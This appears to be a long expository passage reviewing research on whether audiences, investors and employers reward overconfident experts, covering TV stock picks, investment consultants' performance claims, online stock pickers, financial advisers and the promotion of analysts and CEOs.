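Jim Cramer, a former hedge fund manager, recommends stocks on the American television show Mad Money. In 2008 he said that the investment bank Bear Stearns was "fine" a week before it collapsed, which inspired Smith and Wooten's work. One bad call proves little about a forecaster, but other researchers have examined hundreds of his recommendations.

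In *Market Madness*, Engelberg, Sasseville and Williams (2009) studied 391 stocks that Cramer first told viewers to buy between November 2005 and June 2006. His show aired at 6 p.m., after the main stock market had closed. By the next morning, the stocks had risen an average of 3.4% more than similar stocks, and those of the smallest companies had risen 6.7% more. After-hours prices jumped during the hour of the broadcast, not when Cramer recorded the show earlier in the day, so viewers were almost certainly responding to his recommendations.

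Much of the gain then disappeared. When there was no other news about the company, the average recommended stock rose by 3.8% overnight relative to similar stocks, but after 50 trading days it was only 1.1% ahead. Viewers who bought at the next morning's price would have ended up about 2.7 percentage points behind similar stocks. Engelberg and colleagues found little evidence that Cramer could pick stocks, although they had less than two years of returns to judge by. Other traders seem to have noticed the pattern, since the rate of short selling (betting that the price would fall) in the recommended shares rose by about two thirds the next day.

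This example shows the difference between traders and advisers in the economic models. Viewers who bought too late lost money, and the traders who bet against them stood to profit, while Cramer's position depended on having an audience. Lack of information can't fully explain why people kept buying, since two websites listed his recommendations and anyone could have looked up how earlier ones had done.

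It is harder to say whether Cramer's confidence caused the price jumps, because the researchers didn't compare him with a more hesitant presenter. They attribute the jumps to attention, since a show with about 213,000 viewers brings a stock to the notice of many people who hadn't considered buying it. Prices rose more when more households earning over $60,000 were watching, but the number of poorer viewers made no difference. The abstract of the later published version of *Market Madness* reports that Cramer's recommendations to sell had only weak effects. This also fits the attention explanation, since most viewers don't own the stock and so can't sell it. Earlier researchers had found a similar jump and partial reversal after recommendations in the media, including those in The Wall Street Journal, which lacks the show's theatrics.

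Viewers also distinguished between tips Cramer gave in a discussion segment, for which he had prepared detailed reasons, and those he gave callers on the spot in a "lightning round". After controlling for company size and other differences, prices rose by about 2.5 to 3 percentage points less after lightning-round picks. So viewers seem to have cared about how much thought had gone into a tip, or how strongly Cramer favoured it, even though the tips as a group did them little good.

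### Whether audiences want accuracy at all

Audiences may know that a confident pundit is often wrong and enjoy the show anyway. In *Public Intellectuals* (2002), the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner argued that academics who comment on public affairs mainly entertain people and reassure them that clever people share their politics. He thought this did little harm, because nobody acts on the predictions.

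Posner's favourite example was the economist Lester Thurow, who said in the 1980s that the 21st century would belong to Japan. When Japan's economy stagnated in the 1990s, Thurow began saying it would belong to the United States, and his books kept selling. Posner said that pundits don't remind people of their mistakes and that "there is nobody except me keeping track".

In his reply to Gardner and Tetlock, the economist Robin Hanson similarly argued that people read pundits for witty commentary and to associate themselves with impressive people. Hedgehogs suit this purpose because what they stand for is easy to understand. Hanson had heard from a well-connected reporter that a large media firm near Washington had abandoned a project to compile pundits' track records, supposedly because readers weren't interested. Readers who wanted accuracy but misjudged who had it should have welcomed the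 records.

That inference may be wrong, though. In Sah and colleagues' experiment, people with a confident adviser were less willing to pay to check the advice, even though accurate advice could win them money. People who already trust a columnist may likewise see no need for a scorecard. Mad Money is a clear exception to Posner's claim that nobody acts on what pundits say, since some viewers followed its advice with their own money within the hour. Posner may still be right about politics, because a voter who believes a wrong prediction about the Middle East loses much less.

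Audiences can also want entertainment and misjudge accuracy at the same time. According to The American Prospect (2002), Posner himself described commentary as something whose quality buyers can't determine in advance, so they judge it by the author's rhetoric, commitment and credentials. Price and Stone's student participants preferred an overconfident financial adviser who offered neither entertainment nor political support. So people can rely on the confidence heuristic without entertainment or partisanship, but it's unclear how much it adds to a pundit's popularity when both are present.

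If viewers take confidence as a sign of knowledge, a confident pundit from the other party should persuade them more than a hesitant one, but if they watch out of political loyalty and want support for their own side, a confident opponent should annoy them. None of the studies here tested this. Smith and Wooten's Twitter data might have allowed a similar test with baseball fans, who also take sides, but they didn't separate followers by team.

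Tetlock thinks many people want accuracy but can't see what they are giving up when they switch from a boring fox to a charismatic hedgehog. He proposed publishing pundits' scores, and later ran forecasting tournaments that kept score on a much larger scale. But he and Gardner doubted that famous pundits would volunteer to be scored, because their fans already think they have deep insight and almost any realistic score would disappoint them.

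The website PunditTracker tried to score pundits without their cooperation. By 2013 it was grading 120 American pundits from A to F, with extra credit for unlikely predictions that came true. Cramer got an F, while the economist Nouriel Roubini, who had anticipated the American housing crash, got an A+. Moore pointed out that the commentator Pat Buchanan continued to appear on Fox News despite getting a D. Fox's producers may not have known about the grade, or may have cared more about audience ratings.

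The site's founders also thought bold pundits do well because people remember surprising predictions that come true and forget the rest. A pundit who makes 20 independent predictions, each with a 10% chance of coming true, has an 88% chance of getting at least one right. An audience that remembers only the successes will overrate this pundit, even if it cares only about accuracy.

If Posner and Hanson are right, the second premise of the argument that markets reward overconfident experts, that audiences take confidence as a sign of accuracy, is false for much of the media. Overconfident pundits would still do well, because they are more entertaining or more loyal to their side. But publishing their accuracy scores would change little unless enough viewers wanted accuracy and had been misjudging who could provide it.

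Some clients have a use for overconfident forecasters. Tschoegl, who spent six years forecasting the Japanese economy for a Swiss bank, noticed that fund managers consulted several forecasters to learn both the likely outcome and the range of possible ones. He and Armstrong suggest that a sensible client would talk to four foxes, one optimistic hedgehog and one pessimistic hedgehog, then average their forecasts and look at how far apart they were. On this view, hedgehogs who moved towards the consensus would lose their value, and clients would ignore a scenario if the forecaster admitted to not really believing it. This works for a fund manager who hears all six forecasts, but a television viewer who listens only to the hedgehog on their own side hears an overconfident forecast without learning the range of possible outcomes.

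## Records of fund managers, investment consultants and online stock pickers

Investors should be more likely than other clients to have learned to discount unearned confidence. They lose money when they follow bad advice, whereas a television viewer can enjoy a pundit who is usually wrong. They can also check advice against market prices, and the largest investors employ professionals to do this.

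Few studies of finance measure overconfidence itself. Most measure something easily confused with it, such as lack of skill (picks that do no better than other investments), optimism (expecting prices to rise, even if a rise seems only slightly more likely than not) or an exaggerated record (overstating how well past advice did). An adviser can show any of these without being too sure of a forecast, and a client who hires an unskilled adviser hasn't necessarily fallen for a confident one.

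### How investment consultants pick fund managers

Pension funds, university endowments and other large investors often pay investment consultants to recommend fund managers. In 2011 these consultants advised on almost $25 trillion in assets. They sell expert advice and also judge other experts, the fund managers who want their recommendation.

*Picking winners?* (Jenkinson, Jones and Martinez, 2013) uses yearly surveys from 1999 to 2011 to study investment consultants' choices of fund managers. Each year, an average of 29 consultancies named the managers they recommended for investing in American shares. By 2011, these consultancies had about 90% of the world consulting market. The survey company released only how many consultancies recommended each fund, not which ones.

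The consultants also rated the managers on service quality and on "soft" investment factors, such as capable staff and a consistent investment philosophy. A fund whose manager ranked at the top for soft factors got about six more recommendations a year than one whose manager ranked at the bottom. The difference was 1.2 recommendations for service and about half a recommendation for the fund's returns over the previous two years.

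One service rating covered how well managers presented themselves to consultants. Moving from the bottom to the top on this rating alone was associated with 1.2 extra recommendations, more than twice the effect of past returns. This rating is the survey's closest measure of expressed confidence, although managers can present well without sounding sure. A consistent investment philosophy was associated with the largest increase, at 3.2 recommendations. This could favour managers who, like Tetlock's hedgehogs, apply one theory to everything, but it could also favour disciplined ones.

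These figures probably exaggerate the importance of soft factors, because the same consultants supplied both the ratings and the recommendations. A consultant who already likes a manager may rate that manager's philosophy and presentations highly. The data on past returns came from a separate database, so they don't have this problem.

Clients acted on the recommendations. A fund that went from being recommended by no consultants to being recommended by all of them would attract an estimated $2.4 billion more over the following year, after allowing for its past performance. As a share of the fund's assets, the estimated increase was 29%.

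Consultants paid little attention to past returns, but Jenkinson and colleagues found no sign that the soft factors they relied on instead predicted future returns better. Recommended funds returned 7.13% a year before fees, one percentage point less than funds that no consultant recommended. This seems to be because consultants preferred large funds, which tended to do worse. After allowing for size, there was no reliable difference. Funds that had just gained recommendations did no better over the next year or two than funds that had just lost them, so the poor results weren't caused by consultants keeping old recommendations for too long.

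Consultants' clients were moving billions of dollars on advice that had no visible benefit. Consultants may do better with other investments, since American shares are among the hardest to pick well because so many professionals study them.

### How consultants report their own results

Consultants describe their results very differently. The Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, obtained three leading consultancies' recommendations from 2006 to 2015, their claims about how these had performed, and the calculations behind the claims. *Virtual Reality?* (Cookson, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) uses this material to check the claims.

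On average, the consultancies claimed their recommended funds had beaten market benchmarks by 1.73% a year. Cookson and colleagues instead compared each recommended fund with the other funds in the same narrow category, such as those investing in small British companies. By this measure, the recommended funds had returned 0.20% a year less than the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

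Much of the gap came from four reporting practices. One was that all three consultancies compared their recommended funds with a market index rather than with other funds the client could have chosen. Funds for large investors beat their indices on average before fees, so a consultant who picked funds at random would appear skilled. The recommended funds beat their indices by 0.45% a year but trailed comparable funds by 0.20%, so the choice of comparison added 0.65 percentage points a year to their apparent performance.

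The consultancies also counted "backfilled" returns. When a fund joins a database, its manager can add returns from earlier years, and is more likely to do so if those years were good. Some funds had simulated returns, which estimate what a new fund would have earned if it had existed earlier.

One consultancy's results included only funds that had kept its top rating for a fixed period, typically five years. If it removed that rating from a failing fund after four years and nine months, the fund never appeared in its five-year results, which Cookson and colleagues call an opportunity to "forget losers".

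In their calculations, two of the consultancies included about 81% of the recommended funds that were still open to investors, but only 51% of those that had since closed, merged or stopped reporting.

The table shows how much each practice would add to a consultancy's apparent results if all three used it.

| Practice | Average effect on yearly results |
|---|---|
| Comparing with an index instead of similar funds | +0.65 points |
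| Counting only funds that kept their rating for years | +0.48 points |
| Counting backfilled and simulated returns | +0.34 points |
| Leaving out some funds and categories | Too small to distinguish from chance |

Each consultancy's own practices explained between 54% and 71% of its gap. The rest came from factors such as different data sources and different ways of averaging results.

Two of the consultancies also advertised how often their recommended funds had beaten their benchmarks over five years. One said 88% and the other said 76%. When Cookson and colleagues did a similar calculation, without the backfilled returns, they got 74%. But only 52% of the recommended funds had beaten the typical fund in their category, about what chance would produce. Even the funds that consultants told clients to leave had beaten their benchmarks, by 0.50% a year.

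The consultancies exaggerated their results by different amounts, so a client can't correct for the exaggeration by marking them all down equally. Ranking them by their claims gave a different order from ranking them by their results. Foster and Young showed that an unskilled fund manager can produce several years of impressive audited returns. These consultants didn't have to produce the returns, because clients couldn't check their figures. They disclosed little about their methods and nothing about their individual recommendations.

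An exaggerated record can affect clients in much the same way as overconfidence. A trustee who hears that 88% of past recommendations succeeded will presumably expect the next one to succeed too. But the study doesn't show that the consultants were overconfident. They may have known the figures were exaggerated, or they may have believed them and become overconfident as a result. The study also doesn't show that exaggeration won them business, because all three exaggerated and there was no candid rival to compare them with.

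### Trustees who want someone to blame

Pension funds might keep following consultants even if they didn't believe these claims. The trustees who run the funds are often not investment specialists, and they may have to justify a bad choice to members, in which case having followed professional advice is a good defence. British law also requires trustees to take expert advice on investments.

Jenkinson and colleagues describe two earlier findings that support this explanation. Investors who were more sensitive to bad publicity were more likely to use consultants, and investors followed consultants' recommendations even when they expected other managers to do better. The second finding is hard to explain by trust in a confident expert alone, because investors who trusted the consultant should have changed their expectations to match the recommendation.

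The funds that consultants recommended also fit this explanation. Cookson and colleagues found that recommended funds stayed slightly closer to their benchmarks than similar funds, and were less likely to finish among the very best or the very worst. A trustee who fears blame would want such a fund, since one that roughly matches the market rarely embarrasses anyone. These consultants exaggerated their own skill but recommended cautious investments, so they were hardly competing to make the boldest forecast.

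But avoiding blame can't be trustees' only reason for hiring consultants. Most of the largest consultants advertise on their websites how much money their recommendations made, which they would have little reason to do if trustees wanted only a defence. When large investors were asked in a 2011 survey where consultants added the most value, choosing fund managers tied for the most common answer. Some of these investors may have been justifying the expense, but others probably believed what they said.

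The advice is also cheap enough to be worth buying even if clients believe little of what consultants claim. Cookson and colleagues estimate that a client with $1 billion pays a consultant about 0.02% a year, or $200,000, for all kinds of advice. A trustee who dismissed 98% of the claimed $17.3 million would still value the advice at about $346,000, more than the fee.

Jenkinson and colleagues suggest, as a third possibility, that investors value having someone they trust to reassure them through a difficult decision. A confident manner would probably help a consultant do that. It would probably also help trustees defend their decision, because following a consultant who admitted that the recommendation was little better than chance would be hard to justify. So clients in this market could reward confidence without taking it as a sign of accuracy.

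### Whether money goes to confident fund managers

Du, Jiao and colleagues (2019) ran the most direct test in *When Mutual Fund Managers Write Confidently*. They measured how certain managers of mutual funds, which pool the savings of many investors, sounded in 10,813 letters to shareholders from 2006 to 2016. They took an existing list of words that overstate things, removed terms with an ordinary financial meaning, such as "capital", and used an algorithm to group the rest by meaning. One group expressed certainty, with words such as "absolute", "prove" and "verify", and another expressed emotion, with words such as "fantastic" and "awful".

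Du and colleagues did not find that funds with more certain letters attracted more money, as they should have if investors followed the confidence heuristic. The result was the same when they used a different list of words, which members of the public had judged to sound confident.

However, among funds that had recently done badly, those whose managers wrote more confidently did better over the next six months. The difference between fairly low and fairly high confidence (two standard deviations) was worth about 1% a year. After a run of losses, managers who lack skill may find it harder to sound confident than those who were merely unlucky and have reason to stay confident. Investors apparently didn't use this information, although it was available to them.

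Confidence in managers' letters may have remained a sign of skill because it did not attract money. If it had, unskilled managers would have had a reason to write confident letters too, and confidence would soon have become a weaker sign of skill. By contrast, in the experiments in which advisers competed for clients, confidence won business and advisers exaggerated it.

The study doesn't rule out that investors prefer confident managers. Many shareholders probably never read these letters, and counting words is a crude measure of how sure someone sounds. Fund managers pitch to pension funds in person, where posture and tone of voice can matter as much as words. The letters also contained few forecasts that an investor could score, so the study compares confidence with later returns and provides little evidence about calibration.

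Hillert, Niessen-Ruenzi and Ruenzi found in *Mutual Fund Shareholder Letters* (2023) that funds attracted more money when their letters were less negative. The published version (2025) also reports that funds lost money when a letter's tone didn't match their performance. This evidence is about optimism, and it suggests that investors punish exaggeration when they can compare a letter with the fund's results.

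Clients may also end up with overconfident managers without preferring them. *Fund Manager Overconfidence and Investment Narratives* covers more than 4,600 American funds and measures overconfidence by excessive optimism, certainty and self-reference in managers' reports. Good results made managers more overconfident by this measure, and their later returns were lower. CIO's *Want Outperformance?* describes research on funds from 2003 to 2009 that used the same signs and found that managers with moderate confidence did better than those with more or less.

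These findings are compatible with those of Du and colleagues, who found that certainty was a good sign only after poor results. They also found that emotional overstatement was a bad sign, especially in funds that had recently done well.

Investors tend to move money into funds that have done well. In Jenkinson and colleagues' data, a rise from the 25th to the 75th percentile of past performance was associated with an 18% increase in a fund's assets. If success also makes managers overconfident, clients who judge managers only by results will tend to hire them when they are most overconfident. Overconfident managers would then gain influence even if every client ignored how sure they sounded.

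### Stock pickers on StockTwits

Amateurs who recommend shares online do not need to impress consultants or protect trustees. StockTwits is a social network where people post short messages about particular shares and choose whom to follow. *Finfluencers* (Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues, 2024) analysed 72 million of these messages to test whether users followed the people who gave the best advice. The title is short for "financial influencers", which here means anyone who posts recommendations. Half of the accounts with a known follower count had ten followers or fewer.

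Software classed each message as positive, negative or neutral about a share. For each of 29,475 accounts, Kakhbod and colleagues then compared the shares' returns over the next 20 trading days with those a standard model predicted. An account got credit if it was positive about a share that did well or negative about one that did badly. On average, following an account's advice lost 0.67% a month.

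One account's results are weak evidence of skill, because luck affects them so much. For the typical account, the standard error was 2.86 percentage points a month, so results of 3% above or below zero could easily be due to chance. But luck can't explain the results of all the accounts together. If nobody had any skill, about 5% of accounts' results would have passed the usual test of statistical significance, but 19.5% did.

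To separate skill from luck, Kakhbod and colleagues treated each account's measured result as its true skill plus a random error. They assumed that some accounts have positive skill, some have none and some are "antiskilled", meaning that their advice reliably loses money. They then found the mix of the three groups that best fit the results of all the accounts, and used it to estimate each account's chance of belonging to each group.

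A simplified example shows why this helps. Suppose 30% of accounts truly gain 2% a month, 15% gain nothing and 55% lose 2%. One account's advice has averaged a gain of 2% a month, with a standard error of three percentage points. Bayes' rule gives this account only a 46% chance of being skilled and a 35% chance of being antiskilled, because antiskilled accounts are so common that many will have been lucky. With nine times as many independent recommendations, the standard error would fall to one point, and the same average gain would imply a 94% chance of skill.

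In the main estimate, 28% of accounts were skilled, 17% unskilled and 55% antiskilled. These shares depend heavily on the details of the model.

| Version of the model | Skilled | Unskilled | Antiskilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 28% | 17% | 55% |
| Returns over one day instead of 20 | 18% | 54% | 28% |
| Less variety within the skilled and antiskilled groups | 15% | 56% | 27% |
| More variety within those groups | 35% | 0% | 65% |

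The version with less variety fits the data much worse than the main one. But antiskilled accounts clearly outnumber skilled ones in every version, so that finding is more reliable than the claim that most accounts are antiskilled.

The antiskilled also had more followers than the skilled. Kakhbod and colleagues counted followers after the period in which they measured skill, so a few lucky weeks of new followers can't explain the difference. People who had shown more skill before 2016 were no more likely than others to still be posting afterwards.

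This market seems to reward bad advice, but that isn't evidence that followers preferred overconfident people, because the software didn't distinguish between levels of confidence. It gave the same positive score to someone who thought a share might edge up and someone who was certain it would soar. Kakhbod and colleagues mention overconfidence only as one of several possible reasons for antiskill, along with chasing shares that have already risen and deliberately seeking attention. They found that antiskilled accounts were more optimistic than skilled ones, but optimistic accounts had only slightly more followers than others, so optimism explains little of the difference in popularity.

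The strongest predictor of popularity was how often someone posted. An account with twice as many positive or negative messages had about two thirds more followers, and frequent posters were somewhat less likely to be skilled. Followers may take frequent posting as a sign of knowledge, or they may just come across frequent posters more often. Having a large audience may also lead people to post more.

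Another explanation is that followers choose people like themselves, which sociologists call homophily. In the abstract of the 2023 version of *Finfluencers*, Kakhbod and colleagues said that the followings were consistent with homophily. The 2025 abstract instead offers a model in which social media favours engagement over skill. The data don't settle the question. If ordinary investors like to buy shares that have just risen, homophily should make accounts that recommend such shares popular, but these accounts had slightly fewer followers than others.

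Followers' poor choices are also understandable, because StockTwits didn't show them the results that the researchers had calculated. Even with those results, followers could have been almost certain of skill for fewer than 3% of accounts.

### When a platform displays performance

On a trading network in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden, people can see how well others have done before they follow them. The network automatically publishes its users' trades and gives each user a rating from 0 to 3 based on their Sharpe ratio, which measures returns relative to how much they fluctuate. Users in the top 10% get a 3, others in the top half get a 2, and the rest get a 1 if they have made money and a 0 if they haven't.

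Hull and Qi, in *The Impact of Finfluencers on Retail Investment*, studied 5.7 million trades made from 2014 to 2023 by 32,104 users of a platform that rates performance and shows the rating on every user's profile. Compared with users rated 0 who joined in the same year, those rated 1 had 10% more followers, those rated 2 had 15% more and those rated 3 had 26% more. Better performers therefore seem to attract more followers when the platform itself publishes their ratings.

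However, the effect isn't large. The average user rated 0 had 144 followers, and the top rating was associated with only about 38 more. The 100 most followed people had an average rating of just 0.94. If everyone in the top half of users had made money, the average rating on the whole network would be at least 1.1, so the most followed people were probably no better than average. Some may have been popular because the platform automatically made new users follow certain accounts.

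Hull and Qi also found clearer evidence than the StockTwits study that investors follow people like themselves. Living in the same country raised the chance that one user followed another by 6.3 percentage points, and sharing a language raised it by a further 2.1. These are large effects, since the average chance of following any given popular user was about 5%. Men had 15% more followers than women with similar ratings and trading activity. So investors who can see a performance rating still give weight to factors unrelated to performance.

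Hull and Qi's finding about stubborn investors bears more directly on overconfidence. They used a language model to classify how popular users described themselves in their profiles. Users classified as "long-term rational" were 8.3 percentage points more likely to gain any given follower than those whose profiles suggested a naive investor who wanted to learn. "Fanatics", the category for investors with stubborn views, were only 0.6 points more likely than that same group. Stubbornness therefore didn't seem to attract much of an audience here. However, a short profile is weak evidence of how sure someone is about their forecasts, and a patient investor may also be overconfident.

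The contrast with StockTwits suggests, but doesn't prove, that displaying performance helps. The two networks have different users, and the Nordic one publishes actual trades rather than opinions. The studies also measured different things. A high Sharpe ratio can come from luck, so people who follow highly rated investors may still be following unskilled ones. A fair test would show ratings to only some users of an existing network, then compare whom each group followed.

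Following an account roughly doubled the overlap between the follower's holdings and the account owner's. Hull and Qi could separate this influence from shared tastes because the platform assigned new users some accounts to follow almost at random. Followers were selective. They copied index funds, which track a market, but not high-risk products that magnify gains and losses.

Some of the popular accounts belonged to people with ties to the company behind the platform. These people traded more and held more of the company's own products, which earned it extra fees, but their risk-adjusted returns were no better. This looks like salesmanship, although they may sincerely believe in the products.

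### Advisers who follow their own bad advice

An adviser's own investments can help show whether they recommend expensive funds for the commission or because they sincerely but mistakenly believe in them. We would expect only the sincere advisers to buy the funds themselves.

*The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) found that Canadian advisers typically invested their own money the same way they told clients to. They traded often, bought funds that had recently done well, and preferred expensive funds whose managers try to beat the market. An earlier version, from 2018, covers 3,276 advisers and 488,263 clients between 1999 and 2013. The advisers' own funds charged an average of 2.43% a year, slightly more than the 2.36% that clients' funds charged. Both groups did about 3% a year worse than the market after costs and adjusting for risk.

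Linnainmaa and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the advisers bought these funds to persuade clients that they were good investments. Clients could see an adviser's portfolio only if the adviser chose to show it. Advisers invested in similar ways before they joined the industry and after they left, when they had no clients to persuade. They would also have made more money by copying their clients' portfolios, because when they departed from their own advice, they tended to choose even riskier and more expensive funds.

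The overconfident Adviser B would lose money if clients could insist on a bet. These advisers chose to make much the same bet and lost, so most of them probably believed their own advice. But they could have been sincere and wrong without being overconfident, and nobody asked them how sure they were. An adviser who thought expensive funds were 55% likely to beat cheap ones might have bought the same portfolio as one who was certain of it.

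Clients' trading changed when their adviser died or retired and they had to move to a new one, which shows that advisers influenced their clients and didn't only attract people who already agreed with them (homophily). Clients whose advisers had the worst personal returns earned 1.6 percentage points a year less than clients whose advisers had the best.

Clients may have found it hard to notice how much this was costing them. If the market returns 6% a year, $10,000 grows to about $32,000 in 20 years. At 3% a year, it grows to only about $18,000. A client earning 3% ends up with almost half less than they could have had, but their account statements show only the gain.

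Several governments have tried to improve financial advice by removing advisers' incentives to recommend bad products. Australia and Britain banned many of the commissions advisers earned on what they sold. In 2015, economists advising the American president estimated that eliminating conflicts of interest would raise returns on retirement savings by about one percentage point a year. Linnainmaa and colleagues argue that such rules may achieve less than policymakers hope, because an adviser who sincerely believes in expensive funds will recommend them even without a commission. They don't rule out conflicts of interest elsewhere, and they note that a firm could profit from hiring advisers who are sincerely wrong.

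In this case, though, the firms did little to select advisers. The advisers ran their own businesses under the firms' brands, and the firms checked little more than whether they had a licence. Clients decided who stayed in business. Among advisers with more than 100 clients, 98.9% were still working a year later, compared with 81.2% of those with five or fewer. Linnainmaa and colleagues don't report whether this strong selection by clients favoured advisers who got better returns, had a more confident manner or knew more people.

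## Studies of hiring, promotion and status at work

An investor with a bad financial adviser sees little more than an account statement, while an employer can watch people at work, ask their colleagues about them and look up what they predicted last year. If overconfidence brings rewards mainly because clients can't check experts' accuracy, it should bring smaller rewards inside an organisation.

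### Status among colleagues

Anderson, Brion and colleagues (2012) proposed in *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence* that people overrate themselves partly because it earns them status, meaning the respect of a group and influence over what it does. They studied overplacement, the belief that one is better than others, rather than overprecision. In three of their six studies, overconfident people gained higher status, both in groups that met briefly and in those that worked together for longer.

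In one study, about 240 MBA students looked through a list of historical names, events and books and marked the ones they recognised. Some of the items, such as "Queen Shaddock", were invented, so students who marked many of them were claiming knowledge they couldn't have had. At the end of the semester, these students had higher status in their project groups.

A fourth study found that overconfident people looked competent because they talked more, sounded sure, offered more answers and seemed relaxed. The last two studies found that wanting status made people more overconfident, much as Schwardmann and van der Weele's contestants became surer of themselves when they expected to be interviewed.

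These groups had little chance to find out how able each member was. Students on a project see the grade, but can't easily tell whose ideas earned it. *When overconfidence is revealed to others* (Kennedy, Anderson and Moore, 2013) describes three studies in which group members did learn how good the others were. If groups then demoted the overconfident members, overconfidence might eventually hurt those members more than it had first helped them. But the groups still viewed them positively.

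This seems to contradict the experiments in which people turned against confident witnesses and job candidates who proved to be wrong. One likely reason for the difference is that people in groups can show confidence by talking a lot and seeming relaxed, without making a claim that anyone can hold against them. The same was true of the candidates in Tenney and colleagues' study who showed confidence only through posture and voice. Another likely reason is that a colleague who speaks up and suggests answers may be useful even with only average ability, whereas a witness is useful only if their testimony is accurate.

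A group also gives up very little by respecting someone. Employers lose money when they promote the wrong person, so they have more reason to care about accuracy.

### How brokerages promote stock analysts

Stock analysts forecast how much companies will earn, and their employers soon learn how accurate each forecast was. In *Analyzing the Analysts*, Hong and Kubik (2003) used forecasts made between 1983 and 2000 by 12,336 analysts at 619 American brokerages to see what helped an analyst's career.

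Hong and Kubik couldn't observe pay, so they tracked analysts' moves between brokerages of different prestige. Each year the magazine Institutional Investor asks money managers to vote for the best analysts in each industry, and calls the top three "All-Americans". They classed the ten or so brokerages with the most All-Americans as high-status and the rest as low-status. The high-status firms employed about 23% of analysts, and pay at the very top could exceed $15 million a year. Among analysts with at least three years' experience, about 2.7% of those at low-status firms moved up each year, and 7.8% of those at high-status firms moved down.

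To measure accuracy, Hong and Kubik ranked the analysts who covered the same company by the size of their errors. The best forecaster scored 100 and the worst scored 0, and each analyst's overall score was the average across the companies they covered. Ranking analysts within each company avoids penalising those who cover companies with unpredictable earnings. Hong and Kubik counted a forecast as optimistic if it was above the consensus.

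The table shows how belonging to each group changed an analyst's yearly chance of moving, in percentage points, compared with other analysts. The figures for optimism control for accuracy.

| Analysts | Chance of moving up | Chance of moving down |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate tenth | +1.1 | −2.5 (could be chance) |
| Least accurate tenth | −1.4 | +4.8 |
| Most optimistic tenth | +2.5 | −3.2 |
| Least optimistic tenth | −0.3 (could be chance) | +0.4 (could be chance) |

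Brokerages responded to accuracy, mostly by getting rid of their worst forecasters. Extremely inaccurate analysts were 62% more likely than others to move down. For promotion, though, optimism seems to have helped more than accuracy. The most accurate analysts were 52% more likely to move up, while the most optimistic were 90% more likely, even when they were no more accurate.

Analysts between the 75th and 90th percentiles for accuracy were about as likely to move up as those in the top tenth.

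The study shows that brokerages liked optimistic forecasts, but it doesn't show that they liked certainty, because an analyst can be optimistic without being overconfident. One who forecasts earnings of $1.10 a share when the consensus is $1.00 may be very unsure of that figure, and one who forecasts $0.90 may be certain of it. If brokerages had rewarded analysts for backing their own judgement against the consensus, the most pessimistic tenth should have done well too, and they didn't.

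An earlier study suggests that employers disliked boldness, at least in newcomers. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts, and over forecasts that departed from the consensus, even when these were no less accurate. Younger analysts also stayed closer to the consensus than older ones. Reputation models predict this for experts who don't yet know how good they are, whereas a contest that only the best forecaster can win encourages boldness.

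The two studies are compatible because an analyst can be optimistic without being bold. An analyst whose forecasts are slightly above the consensus for every company would count as extremely optimistic, but none of those forecasts would stand out.

### Employers who profit from inaccurate forecasts

Brokerages had the information they needed to promote the most accurate analysts, but they also had reasons to want optimistic ones. They earn fees for helping companies sell shares to the public, and optimistic forecasts help sell those shares at a high price. They also earn commissions when clients trade, and an optimistic forecast can bring in new buyers. A pessimistic forecast mostly interests people who already own the share, because few investors bet on prices falling.

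Hong and Kubik tested this explanation by looking at analysts who covered companies that their own employer had recently helped take public. Inaccurate analysts were less likely to be demoted if they covered more of these companies. Hong and Kubik estimated that the least accurate tenth of analysts faced no extra risk of demotion once such companies made up about a tenth of the ones they covered. Optimism also seemed to protect these analysts more than it protected others. Both results are only marginally significant, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

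The penalty for inaccuracy also seems to have shrunk during the share boom of the late 1990s, when promoting shares was especially profitable. Being in the least accurate tenth had an estimated effect on moves down that was about five sixths smaller after 1995 than before, though this result is also only marginally significant. Optimism appeared to matter more in those years, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

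Hong and Kubik mention a well-known example from this period. Jonathan Cohen, an analyst at the investment bank Merrill Lynch, used traditional valuation models and couldn't accept the figures that technology companies' managers gave him. After he left, Merrill hired Henry Blodget, who willingly followed managers' projections. When the internet shares that Blodget had championed collapsed, Merrill assigned him to cover Microsoft, a job many analysts wanted.

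An employer that rewards optimism for these reasons already knows how accurate its analysts are, so giving it more information about their accuracy would change little. Its clients, unlike the employer, may mistake the optimism for skill, and they are the ones who lose money if the forecasts are wrong.

Brokerages can't ignore accuracy altogether, because they need analysts whom large investors trust. But a good reputation with those investors could protect an inaccurate analyst. Among analysts whom money managers had just voted onto the All-American first team, those in the least accurate tenth were no more likely to move down than the others.

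### How a promotion contest selects people who underestimate risk

A company trying only to increase its own value, with no interest in misleading anyone, may still promote overconfident people. *Overconfidence, CEO Selection, and Corporate Governance* (Goel and Thakor, 2008) models a company that chooses its next chief executive from among its managers.

The board wants to promote the most able manager but can't observe ability directly, so it promotes whoever gets the best results. Some of the managers are overconfident, meaning they underestimate how risky their projects are. All the managers dislike risk, so those who underestimate it choose riskier projects. Riskier projects produce more very good results as well as more very bad ones, and only a very good result wins the promotion. Overconfident managers are therefore more likely than rational ones to be promoted.

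For example, suppose ten equally able managers compete to become chief executive. Eight choose a project that is certain to earn $10 million. The other two choose one that has an even chance of earning $18 million or nothing, because they underestimate how likely it is to fail. The risky project earns only $9 million on average, but there is a 75% chance that at least one of the two will earn $18 million and win the job. Across many such contests, overconfident people would make up a fifth of the managers but three quarters of the chief executives.

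Unlike the people in the forecasting contests described earlier, who exaggerated on purpose, these managers act on what they sincerely think. The contest selects the ones who are wrong about risk, even though the board never hears how sure any of them are.

In Goel and Thakor's model, the board deliberately promotes overconfident managers, knowing that they sometimes make investments that destroy value. Chief executives who dislike risk may turn down projects that would benefit shareholders, who can take more risk because they can spread their money over many companies. Some overconfidence offsets this excessive caution and makes the company more valuable. Too much does harm, partly because overconfident chief executives don't spend enough on finding out whether a project is good. The board therefore fires chief executives who are far too confident or far too timid.

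This theoretical result is hard to check against real companies. *Manager Attribute and CEO Selection* found that overconfident chief executives are disproportionately common in innovative industries. That fits the model, because the bigger the gambles on offer, the more a promotion contest favours people who take them. But the same pattern would appear if innovative companies sought out overconfident people, or if overconfident people preferred to work there.

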